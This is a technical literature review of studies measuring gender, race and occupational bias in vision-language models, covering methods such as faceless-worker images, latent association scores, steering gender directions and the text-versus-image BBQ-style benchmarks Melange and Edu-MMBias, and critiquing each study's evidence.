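*ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) placed two faces side by side and asked a model to locate, for example, the nurse. The faces in each pair matched in age and differed in either gender or race, but not both. They were closely cropped, which removed most clothing and background. The study tested LLaVA-v1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and CogVLM on ten occupations.

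In the gender comparisons, the models chose the face of the favoured gender about 83% to 88% of the time on average. The gender they favoured agreed with US labour statistics for about nine of the ten jobs, all except therapist. Race also affected the choice. LLaVA-v1.5 picked the Black face as the firefighter in 80% of the comparisons between a Black and an Asian person. Jiang and colleagues did not ask the models to locate just "the person", so a general preference for certain faces could explain part of these results.

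In the language-side test, the model is shown pictures without people and has to complete a sentence about someone's gender. The test covers hobbies, habits and possessions but leaves out occupations, because pictures of firefighters or nurses usually reveal the worker's gender. A blank white picture serves as the control. The table gives the share of "male" answers minus the share of "female" answers, in percentage points, first with the blank image and then with the real picture.

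| Sentence about | LLaVA-v1.5 | MiniGPT-v2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who climbs this mountain | +62 → +100 | +50.5 → +51.5 | +100 → +100 |
| The person who prepares this meal | −68 → −9 | 0 → −6 | +4 → −33.5 |
| The person who paints this painting | −6 → −55 | 0 → −46 | +4 → −69 |

For mountain climbing, the words alone produced most or all of the association with men. For painting, the association with women appeared only when the picture was included, even though the sentence already named the activity. The picture of a meal weakened LLaVA-v1.5's association of cooking with women and strengthened CogVLM's. A text prior can therefore predict the answer well for one activity and poorly for another, even within the same model. These activities are not jobs, and a blank image may affect a model differently from no image, so the result can't be applied directly to occupations.

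### Photographs that do not show a job

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* used 5,000 real photographs, selected by having another VLM discard any in which it could recognise a particular job. The researchers then asked 22 open models whether the person pictured would suit each of 40 occupations, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as options. The model has to connect gender and job itself, because the person's gender appears only in the picture and the job only in the question.

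The researchers called a model biased on an occupation if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). Three models in the InternVL2 series were biased on more than 80% of the occupations, while most models in the LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM series were biased on fewer than 40%. The models most strongly associated men with jobs such as construction worker and carpenter, and women with jobs such as hairdresser and nurse. With so many photographs, even a small difference can be significant, so these percentages do not measure how large the differences were.

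The LLaVA-1.6 series comes close to the test missing from GenderBias-VL because its models use different language backbones. The version built on Mistral was biased on 72% of occupations and the one built on Hermes on 80%, but the two built on Vicuna were among the least biased of all 22 models. The researchers consider Vicuna the likely reason. This is better evidence for the role of the backbone than the correlation of 0.77 because it compares models from one series. However, the Hermes version is also much larger. A backbone could also lower the score by making the model answer "unsure" more often, and the share of "unsure" answers varied considerably within the series.

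In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the language backbones of five models to make "yes" and "no" equally probable. Among occupations not used in this training, the average share with a significant bias fell from 56% to 29%. The backbone can therefore control how much of the bias reaches the answer. This does not show that the bias began there, since training a model to make the two answers equally probable would reduce bias from any source.

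### Backgrounds, objects and clothing

Photographs of men and women differ in their backgrounds and objects as well as in the people shown. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues blacked out the person in photographs from four common test sets and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest of the picture. It was right 58% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier given a list of the objects in the picture was right 71% to 81% of the time.

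The team then measured how much these features affect bias scores. They asked generative VLMs similar yes-or-no questions about personality, skills and occupations, and measured bias as the gap between men and women in the share of "yes" answers. One of their test sets was FACET, the source of Ji and colleagues' photographs. Masking 10% of the objects in FACET changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's gap by 19%, and masking 30% changed it by 55%. Masking objects also moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model on FACET to the second most biased. Changes in lighting, which is only weakly related to gender in most of the sets, had little effect.

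Some of the largest percentage changes may be only a few points. Slightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision's gap between men and women on another test set by 166%, which is about what an increase from 1 point to 2.7 points would produce. Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests reflect incidental features rather than actual gender bias, but their results show only that the scores are unstable. Blurring a picture can change a model's answers about everyone, so a change in the gap does not prove that the background caused the original gap.

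The problem probably affects the 22-model study less, because its researchers cropped many of the photographs and removed visible jobs. Clothing and hairstyle remained.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, tested how much bias remains when little besides the face changes. They took 48 real photographs of people in six occupations, edited each face to show ten combinations of race and gender, and asked newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate the person's salary and education.

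Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers for each gender differed less from its answers for everyone with the edited photographs than with VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs in which clothing and background vary freely. In the salary task, the difference was 44% smaller for women and 59% smaller for men. In the education task, it was about 80% to 90% smaller. The two sets also show different people and scenes, so the tighter control may not account for all of the reduction.

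Even so, the four models with usable answers placed men in higher salary brackets than women, and most of them placed white people above most other groups. The face is the most likely cause of these differences, because the job and the rest of the photograph were the same for everyone. However, the differences are in the pay a model assigns within a known job, not in which job it assigns to a person.

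## Faceless workers: what models guess when the image hides gender

The face-only experiments changed a person's apparent gender and kept the job the same. Marin-Llobet and colleagues instead hid the person's gender and varied the job. If a model's answers differ between jobs, the difference must come from the job or from gender cues left in the pictures.

They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations. They tested four open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral and InternVL2.5. For every picture, each model received an open-ended prompt to describe what the person was doing and a forced-choice prompt to guess "male" or "female".

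### Neutral descriptions, male guesses

The two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender in their descriptions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute this to alignment training. LLaVA was less consistent, describing 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men.

When forced to choose, the models mostly answered "male". The table gives the percentage of "female" answers for nine of the occupations and the average for all 15.

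| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-v1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 37 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| Scientist | 49.4 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Librarian | 84.9 | 37 | 48 | 22 | 23 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 67 | 65 | 42 | 53 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 60 | 53 | 27 | 47 |
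| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 88 | 80 | 60 | 88 |
| Average of all 15 | 58.3 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 12.5 | 18.1 |

Although 92% of US hairdressers are women, the models answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdresser pictures. Three of the four models answered mostly "female" for nurses, and all four did for makeup artists. No model made the opposite error of answering mostly "female" for an occupation in which most US workers are men.

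The averages indicate a strong male default under this prompt, but the models' answers still differed between jobs. Averaged over the four models, the share of "female" answers has a rank correlation of 0.73 with the share of women in the workforce.

A single default cannot explain the whole pattern, however. If a model had accurate associations for every job and a fixed lean towards "male", its log-odds of "female" would differ from the workforce figures by the same amount for every job. In Qwen2-VL, they are 4.4 below the workforce figure for hairdressers and 2.1 above it for pilots. All four models guessed "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers, a pattern they are unlikely to have learned from text or photographs. Something in these pictures, such as posture or build, is a more plausible cause. If people also took most of the faceless hairdressers for men, the pictures would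 be less ambiguous than intended.

The percentages also don't measure how strongly a model favors one gender. Each model gave one answer per picture, and if it always gave the more probable answer, a probability of 0.55 for "male" in every picture would produce 100% "male" answers. Log-odds computed from the output probabilities would distinguish a slight tendency from a strong one.

The prompt may also contribute, because it lists "male" before "female". Xiao and colleagues found that some models, including LLaVA-1.5, choose largely by the position of the options. LLaVA-v1.6's answers about hairdressers suggest that the prompt matters a great deal. In its open-ended descriptions, it referred to 27% of them as women and 8% as men, but when forced to choose, it answered "male" for 97%. For at least 14 of the 60 pictures, it must have described a woman but guessed "male".

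Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not report the results of their forced-choice run without an image, which would have shown each model's general default. It is therefore unclear how much of the male lean was already present in answers to the question alone, before a picture was added.

In a further test, Qwen2-VL had to list the visual cues before guessing. For one florist, it wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women", added that the job is not gender-specific, and guessed "male". Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret this as the model overriding a stereotype it has learned. The text shows that the model recognised the job and could produce the stereotype, but it is weaker evidence of why the model guessed "male", since a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer.

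### LALS, a score for image tokens

Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) to test whether the models internally represent these workers as male. It measures whether an image token, the vector for one patch of the picture, is closer to female or male words. They compute it inside the language backbone, where each layer updates the vectors.

The method adapts a technique from *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) for describing image tokens in words. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million captions through a language model and stored the words' vectors. For each image token, they looked up the most similar stored vectors. A patch showing a tall building, for example, matched the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. Across 15 VLMs, an average of 68% of image tokens had at least one match that fitted the picture,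 according to GPT-5.

LALS replaces the captions with gendered words and has four steps:

1. Embed a list of female words, such as "mother" and "actress", and an equally long list of male words. Female words count as +1 and male words as −1.
2. Take the vector of each image token at a chosen layer and project it into the same space as the words.
3. Find the 20 words with the highest cosine similarity to the token and average their values.
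4. Average the scores of the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly in either direction.

If 14 of the 20 words nearest to a patch were female and six were male, the patch would score (14 − 6)/20, or +0.40. In a picture of 400 patches, only the most extreme 5%, or 20 patches, would count towards the final score, so a cap or an apron could determine it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues chose 5% because it worked best on pictures with visible gender.

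### What the checks of LALS support

LALS responds to visible gender. Adding a man to a picture of a kitchen made the score lean male where he stood, and adding a woman to the same kitchen made it lean female. Ten pictures without people had an average score of +0.001.

When Marin-Llobet and colleagues randomly reassigned the "female" and "male" labels of the words, 98% of the signal disappeared, so the score depends on which words carry which label. But shuffling would remove the signal whether it came from an association with women or from something else the female words have in common, so the test doesn't show which of these the score measures.

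They also tried 10, 20 and 50 nearest words, and the gap between female and male pictures changed by less than 15%. Their main published list has only 21 words for each gender, so a search of that list for 50 neighbours would include all 42 words and always give a score of zero. The database they searched must therefore have contained more than 42 vectors.

The most independent check used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained it on 200 examples with visible gender, and it was right 97% of the time at layer 4 and 94.5% at layer 16. On the ambiguous pictures, its estimates correlated with LALS at r = 0.52 (p = 0.003, which implies about 30 pictures). The two measures therefore share only about 27% of their variance and are far from interchangeable. Some disagreement is to be expected because the probe was trained on images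 that show the faces and bodies hidden in the ambiguous pictures.

### Female associations that peak in the middle layers

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then tracked the score across the layers, using 25 pictures per occupation. Firefighters and construction workers leaned male in all layers. Nurses and makeup artists leaned female throughout, with scores that peaked at 50% to 80% of the scale about three quarters of the way through, then declined somewhat. Scores for florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers reached only about 25% to 40% on the female side in the middle layers and fell sharply near the end, sometimes crossing to the male side. The models mostly guessed "male" for these jobs despite the female-leaning internal score.

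They describe the late layers as a filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. The four models' answers fit this account poorly. LLaVA's female signal fell the least in the late layers, yet it gave the fewest "female" answers, 12.5% on average. InternVL2.5 suppressed the female signal most in those layers but answered "female" 18.1% of the time.

A simpler explanation, which needs no filter, is that the models may generally default to "male" and answer "female" only when the female signal is strong enough to override that default. This would explain why nurses and makeup artists, which had the highest peaks, also received the most "female" answers, while the weaker signals for florists and hairdressers had little effect.

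The fall may also be partly an artefact of the projection. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues corrected their results for three models, including Qwen2-VL-7B. At some layers, a few stored vectors had become the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling the vectors removed the problem. If a few male words matched most image tokens in this way in the late layers, every picture would shift towards "male". Female signals would shrink and male ones would grow, which is the same pattern the supposed filter would produce.

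It is not known whether this happened with the gendered word lists. The near-zero scores for pictures without people are evidence against it, if they come from the late layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how much their results depend on the projection. Differences between occupations at the same layer are more reliable evidence than changes from layer to layer, because a shift that affects every picture cancels out.

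### The occupation's name without an image

The most direct comparison for text priors used only Qwen2-VL. Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave the model occupation names without pictures and computed LALS for the word tokens. The female signal for "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew in the late layers, but it fell when the model was shown pictures of the same occupations. They conclude that the associations "originate in the vision encoder rather than the language backbone".

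The growing signal is good evidence that Qwen2-VL has a text prior linking these three jobs with women. The difference in late behaviour also shows that the model processes the word and the picture differently. But it doesn't show where the association in the picture came from, for two reasons.

First, the fall happens inside the language backbone. The vision encoder finishes before the backbone's first layer, so it cannot cause a change between two later layers. An association that came entirely from the encoder should also be present at the start, but the female signal for florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers rose through the early layers. The backbone may have added to it while combining the patches into a recognisable job. But the early scores are the least reliable, so part of the rise could reflect tokens becoming easier to compare with words.

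Second, developers usually train a VLM to predict only the words of its answer, so word tokens and image tokens have different roles. In the late layers, the vector for "nurse" helps to predict what comes next, which may well be a gendered word. An image token isn't trained to predict what comes next, so it doesn't need to keep its information once later words have used it. Its female signal could therefore fade even if the association had come from the backbone.

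In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that about 60% of image tokens in models such as LLaVA-1.5 carry information about the particular image when they enter the backbone, and that a single token can hold an object's identity, colour and shape. For most standard tasks, skipping the backbone's usual processing of image tokens had little effect on accuracy.

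The vision encoder could therefore supply "flowers", "apron" and "shop", and the backbone could link florists with women. Fan and colleagues did not test gender, so that link might instead come from the encoder. A purely visual origin fits less well with *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, which found that LLaVA-1.5's answers about gender and occupation were most sensitive to changes in the language layers.

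A better comparison would name the job with and without the picture, then measure the score at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. Repeating the text-only part with Qwen2-7B, the language model on which Qwen2-VL was built, would show what that model had learned before it was trained on images.

### Pink scrubs and pink hats

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also changed the colour of one garment and nothing else in the picture. In Qwen2-VL, a pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones. Since the job stayed the same, the colour must have caused the change.

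This result shows that a visual cue can change the model's internal gender association beyond what the job contributes. The paper reports the effect only on LALS, not on the models' guesses, so it does not quite count as image-grounded bias, which would require a difference in the answer.

It also leaves open whether the model learned to link pink with women from photographs of clothes and toys or from sentences about them. LALS compares image tokens with words, so a token that encodes the colour pink could score as female simply because "pink" and "girl" are close in the text space. The text-only test covered occupation names, not colours. Giving the model the phrases "a nurse in pink scrubs" and "a nurse in blue scrubs" would show whether words alone produce the same difference.

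In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues searched a small gallery of clearly gendered pictures for the closest matches to the ambiguous ones. Women appeared in about 70% to 80% of the matches for florists and preschool teachers, and in almost none of those for construction workers. But the women in the gallery worked indoors in service jobs and the men worked outdoors in physical ones, so the search may have matched the setting instead of the gender.

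### Before instruction tuning

To test whether alignment training causes the late fall in the female signal, the study compared the ordinary Qwen2-VL with its base version, which has not been instruction-tuned. The two had similar profiles across occupations, and the signal fell in both, though less in the base version. Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the pattern but not to create it.

The base version had already learned from both images and text. The comparison therefore rules out instruction tuning as the only source, but it cannot distinguish between what Qwen2-VL learned from text and what it learned from images. Doing so would again require testing Qwen2-7B.

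### Removing and adding a gender direction

The next experiment tested whether the internal signal affects the answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the male words from that of the female words to get a "gender direction". If **d** is this direction, scaled to a length of 1, and **h** is an image token's vector, they replaced **h** at layer 16 with:

h − (h · d)d

This removes the part of the vector that points along the gender direction. The researchers left the question's text tokens unchanged and asked the model to guess again, using 20 pictures per occupation.

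| Occupation | "Female" before | "Female" after | Net change in number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% | −7 |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% | −4 |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% | −3 |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% | −2 |

The result for nurses is the strongest evidence that gender information in the image tokens influences the answer. The other changes are all in the same direction, but each involves only two to four pictures. The share for firefighters stayed at 0%, but it could not have fallen any lower, so it doesn't show that the effect is specific to female associations.

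They also did the reverse, adding a female direction derived from pictures of women to the image tokens of three occupations for which the models mostly guessed "male". Adding it in the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100% for Qwen2-VL and to about 97% for LLaVA. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect, so general damage to the vectors does not explain the change.

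Adding the female direction in the late layers did not change the answers, which casts some doubt on the idea of a late filter. If the answer no longer depends on the image tokens by that stage, losing the female signal in them cannot be what makes the model guess "male". However, vectors in the late layers are several times longer, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues note, so the same addition was proportionally smaller there.

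Both experiments show that a gender signal in the middle of the backbone helps determine the answer. Neither shows whether the signal came from the vision encoder or was added by the backbone's earlier layers. The first experiment used a direction computed from words, so words and image tokens must represent gender partly in the same way. We would expect this overlap if the backbone applied its text associations to pictures, but training the connector to match pictures with words could also produce it.

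### Robots in place of workers

To hide demographic cues in another way, Sathe, Jain and Sitaram (2024) had ChatGPT write short descriptions of people at work, such as someone decorating a cake, and DALL-E 3 draw each scene with a humanoid robot as the worker. They checked by hand that the scenes revealed the job but not the worker's gender, race or age. The resulting dataset, presented in *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, has 1,016 pairs of descriptions and pictures.

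The direct question about gender offered "male", "female" and "no preference" as options. The prompt named the occupation and the action whether or not it included the picture, so answering did not require recognising the job. Marin-Llobet and colleagues' forced-choice test lacks this control.

Sathe and colleagues used two scores. If F, M and n are the numbers of "female", "male" and "no preference" answers and N is the total:

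average gender = (F − M) / (F + M)

neutrality = (smaller of F and M, plus n) / (larger of F and M, plus N)

Average gender runs from −1, when every gendered answer is "male", to +1, when every gendered answer is "female". Neutrality is 1 only if the model always answers "no preference". If each model answered all 1,016 prompts, the published scores together imply the following answer counts.

| Text-only model | F | M | n | Model with image | F | M | n |
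|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Chat | 204 | 588 | 224 | LLaVA | 131 | 507 | 378 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 537 | 239 | 240 | ViP-LLaVA | 626 | 270 | 120 |
| Gemini Pro | 156 | 23 | 837 | Gemini Pro Vision | 22 | 62 | 932 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 25 | 960 | GPT-4V | 35 | 6 | 975 |
| CoDi | 158 | 605 | 253 | CoDi | 188 | 756 | 72 |

Every pair except Gemini's leaned toward the same gender with and without the picture. CoDi's average gender score barely changed, from −0.59 to −0.60, and Mistral-Instruct's +0.38 is close to ViP-LLaVA's +0.40. These results are consistent with the language side setting the overall lean. But CoDi is the only open model that Sathe and colleagues tested in both conditions. LLaMA-Chat and Mistral-Instruct are related to the language backbones in LLaVA and ViP-LLaVA but may not be identical to them.

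The commercial models' scores are based on few gendered answers. GPT-4V's average gender of +0.71 comes from only 41 answers, so it is weak evidence of a strong lean towards women. When the prompt named the occupation but not the action, the score was −0.71.

Whether Gemini leaned male or female also depended on the wording of the question. Sathe and colleagues asked the models to act as a casting director and choose Brad Pitt, Angelina Jolie or neither to play the worker. Here Gemini leaned male without the picture (−0.81) and female with it (+0.87), the reverse of its answers to the direct question.

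Adding a picture had no consistent effect on the size of the bias either. Across the direct and casting questions, models were less neutral on gender with the picture in six of the ten comparisons and more neutral in four. The results for race and age were also mixed. With a picture, CoDi became less neutral on both, as its scores fell from 0.25 to 0.14 on race and from 0.24 to 0.08 on age, while Gemini became more neutral on both for the direct question. The text-only scores for race and age are unsigned, so they do not show which groups the models favoured.

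The two conditions also used differently worded prompts. The text-only prompt asked about a "human subject", while the other asked for the gender of the central subject in a picture of a robot. "No preference" is a more natural answer for a robot, which could explain why LLaVA and Gemini gave it more often with the picture.

These totals mainly reflect each model's general default, because they combine hundreds of occupations. Sathe and colleagues found that most models leaned the same way across the professions they examined. In their study, Mistral-Instruct and ViP-LLaVA leaned female. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, which also has a Mistral backbone, guessed "male" for 87.5% of Marin-Llobet and colleagues' faceless workers. The two studies used different models, pictures and questions, but the contrast is a reason not to predict a VLM's default from its backbone's family.

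*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a larger gender bias with pictures in which gender was visible than with text alone. Models wrote stories for a user whose gender they learned from a sentence or a picture. The gender bias score was 21.43 for the text-only Qwen2.5-7B and 27.32 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the picture. Because both the model and the input changed, the increase could come from training on images or from the way the model learned the user's gender.

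### When the model draws the worker

Sathe and colleagues also had models draw a human worker, either from the description or by replacing the robot in the picture. Another model then judged the gender of the person drawn. CoDi, which they tested in all four combinations, leaned male each time:

| Input | Answer in words | Generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | −0.59 | −0.85 |
| Text and picture | −0.60 | −0.75 |

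Changing the output from words to pictures increased the skew toward men more than adding a picture to the input did. Given only text, the dedicated image generators also drew mostly men. DALL-E 3 drew 751 men and 123 women, and Stable Diffusion XL drew 1,001 men and 12 women.

Averages like these can hide large differences between jobs. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), 61.0% of 965 generated images showed men. The share was 93.0% for stereotypically male professions, 68.3% for professions without a strong stereotype and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. These generators defaulted to men when the profession had no strong stereotype, but they mostly drew women in stereotypically female professions, unlike the VLMs that guessed "male" for nearly every faceless hairdresser.

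## The same question asked in words and in pictures

The faceless-worker experiments hid the person's gender. In other experiments, researchers tell the model the person's group in a sentence in one condition and show it in a picture in the other. If nothing else changes, any difference between the answers comes from the form of the cue. Xiao and colleagues also moved the gender cue between picture and question, but they kept a picture in every condition. These experiments include a text-only condition, which measures a text prior.

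### A secretary, a board chair and a third option

Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, used this design to test 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They took their scenarios from BBQ, a public question set for testing language models for social bias. In one scenario, a board meeting could not start on time because a man and a woman were late. One version of the question asks who the secretary was, and another who the board chair was. The scenario does not contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The stereotypical responses are that the woman was the secretary and that the man was the chair.

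| Setting | What the model receives with the question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The sentence about the man and the woman | The man, the woman, unknown |
| Image only | A generated picture of a man and a woman in a suitable setting | Left, right, unknown |
| Image with context | The same picture and a neutral description that names neither person | Left, right, unknown |

If the woman is on the left, "left" is the stereotypical answer for the secretary and "right" for the chair. A model that always followed the stereotype would choose each person half the time, so a count that ignored which question was asked would show no bias. Rezaei and colleagues found this problem in their own data, where scoring each question separately raised agreement with stereotypes from 49.6% to 77.0%.

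### How a neutral answer can hide a text prior

The main measure is the share of answers that are neutral, such as "unknown" or "cannot tell". A model can have a high share because it doesn't associate the job with either gender, or because it does but has learned not to give that gender as its answer.

In an invented example, a model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.98, "the woman" 0.018 and "the man" 0.002. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will answer "unknown" every time. But the log-odds of the woman over the man are ln(0.018/0.002), or +2.20, the same as in a model that never answers "unknown" and chooses the woman 90% of the time.

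BBQ's usual bias score has the same limitation. *PakBBQ* (2025), a culturally adapted version of the test, gives a formula that for ambiguous questions amounts to:

score = (1 − share of "unknown" answers) × (2 × stereotypical share of the other answers − 1)

A model that answers "unknown" 99% of the time cannot score above 0.01, even if all its other answers follow the stereotype.

Models learn to answer neutrally mainly in post-training, the stage after they have learned to predict text. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) found that nearly all refusals to assign a gender came from Gemini-3-flash and instruction-tuned open models. The matching base models, which had no post-training, rarely declined. In the faceless-worker study, Marin-Llobet and colleagues found a similar contrast within single models, which described workers neutrally but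 mostly guessed that they were male.

Post-training does not seem to remove associations between occupations and gender. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the language model OLMo 3 7B through three stages of post-training. At each stage, the model wrote stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. The odds that the worker was a woman rose to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times those of the base model. But large differences between occupations remained, and occupation had a far greater effect than post-training. The odds of a woman were roughly 1,400 times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter.

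The size of the first increase is uncertain because the base model's prompt was the opening of a first-person text instead of an instruction. The statistical model also assumes that each stage shifts every occupation's log-odds equally, so these odds ratios cannot show whether the gaps between occupations narrowed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning generally raised the level of expertise in the models' answers but did not substantially change the order of the demographic groups.

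A low text-only score is therefore weak evidence that a model with this training has no text prior. The problem is worse when researchers subtract that score from the score with pictures, because anything that makes neutral answers less common will look like bias added by the picture.

### Fewer neutral answers, but less consistent stereotypes

All 23 models gave fewer neutral answers with pictures. The table shows the share of neutral answers for six of them and the average for all 23.

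| Model | Text only | Image only | Image with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.0% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.8% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95.6% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 91.7% | 78.5% | 85.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 90.9% | 38.4% | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Average of all 23 | 79.4% | 50.3% | 54.9% |

The average score fell by 29.1 percentage points with pictures. The smallest fall was 9.8 points, in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the largest was 52.5, in InternVL3.5-38B. A high text-only score did not guarantee a small fall. The two Qwen3.6 models had nearly the same score without pictures but differed by almost 26 points with them.

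Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the cause is the design of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token. But InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, which has the same kind of design, lost only 13.2 points, far less than the conventional InternVL3.5-38B.

These averages cover seven categories: age, gender, appearance, socioeconomic status, race, religion and disability. Neutral answers were generally most common for race and religion and least common for age and appearance. The 29-point fall is therefore not an estimate for gender alone, and even less for occupations, which only some of the questions mention.

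The neutral share also does not measure stereotyping, because a model that chose between the man and the woman at random would have a neutral share of zero but no stereotype. The answers in which a model chose one person are therefore at least as informative. Averaged over the models, 85.3% of these answers followed the stereotype in the text-only setting, compared with 72.5% with the image alone and 73.3% with the image and context. The 77.0% figure is the average over all three settings.

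Combining these rates with the neutral shares gives an approximate breakdown of 100 answers:

| Type of answer | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 79.4 | 50.3 |
| Stereotypical | 17.6 | 36.0 |
| Counter-stereotypical | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| BBQ bias score | 0.146 | 0.224 |

The breakdown is rough because the stereotype rates leave out socioeconomic status and most of the race scenarios, but it shows why the choice of measure matters. With pictures, stereotypical answers doubled and counter-stereotypical answers more than quadrupled. The BBQ score rose by about half, but the odds that a committed answer was stereotypical fell from 5.8:1 to 2.6:1, a log-odds shift of −0.79.

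This does not prove that pictures weaken the associations. In text, the models may commit to an answer only where their association is strong. If they also commit on those questions when given pictures, the other 29 committed answers split about 18 to 11 in favour of the stereotype. Pictures could produce this split by making neutral answers less likely on questions where the model's association is weak.

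### Left and right instead of "man" and "woman"

Rezaei and colleagues checked whether seven models could recognise the people by asking which person in each picture had the relevant attribute, for example who looked wealthier. Average accuracy was 90.5% to 93.1% with this question and 92.4% to 95.3% with a second version. For gender it was 99.7%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B did about as well as the others, yet it almost never gave a neutral answer. Counting only the pictures a model had recognised correctly changed its share of neutral answers by at most about one percentage point, so differences in recognition do not explain the differences in neutrality.

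The recognition test also used "left" and "right", so the models could evidently handle those answers. But it had no "unknown" option, so it does not show whether the new wording makes a neutral answer less likely. Answering "the woman" to "Who was the secretary?" openly states a stereotype, whereas answering "left" does not. A model trained to avoid stereotypical statements might therefore avoid "the woman" more often than "left", even if its associations were identical. To test this, a text-only question could place the woman on the left and the man on the right, and offer "left" and "right" as options.

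The order of the options is a less likely explanation. Moving the neutral answer between the letters A, B and C changed Qwen3-VL-8B's share of neutral answers by no more than one point in either setting. BBQ also reverses the order of the two people, which helps cancel any preference for one position.

The image-only setting removes the sentence about the meeting as well as the words "man" and "woman". Adding a neutral description raised the average share of neutral answers by 4.7 points, but the average was still about 24 points below the text-only figure. Missing context may therefore explain a small part of the drop.

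Results from another benchmark, SBBench, suggest that the form of the question could matter more. SBBench also pairs BBQ-style questions with pictures, but it names the people in writing, which Rezaei and colleagues criticise. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that InternVL3.5-38B declined to answer or was unsure on 80% of a sample of SBBench prompts. In Melange, 38.4% of the model's answers were neutral. The two tests use different pictures and questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the wording, but the SBBench result shows that a model can remain mostly neutral when it receives pictures.

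Familiarity with BBQ could also widen the gap. The test has been public since 2021, and a model may have learned from it, or from similar material, that "unknown" is the correct answer to such questions. This would help with all of Melange's questions, since they are all ambiguous, but it would probably help most with BBQ's original wording. The researchers did not test for familiarity, which they could do by writing new scenarios and asking about them in both forms.

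Finally, the pictures contain more information than the words "man" and "woman". When comparing genders, the researchers matched the two people on age and race but did not control clothing or facial expression. If the image generator gave more of the men suits, a model might choose the man as board chair because of the suit.

### GPT-4o and the students

*Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's responses to students described in words with its responses to pictures of students. In an association task, the model classified each student as "education-related" or "non-education-related". In a choice task, it recommended one of two equally qualified students for an opportunity. Each task produces an index from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and the distance from 0.5 is the severity of the bias.

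| Attribute | Association, text | Association, image | Choice, text | Choice, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobbies | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

None of the text results was statistically significant. The image results were significant for race, socioeconomic status and health, but not for gender or hobbies. Li and colleagues conclude that pictures act as a "backdoor" past safeguards that work on text.

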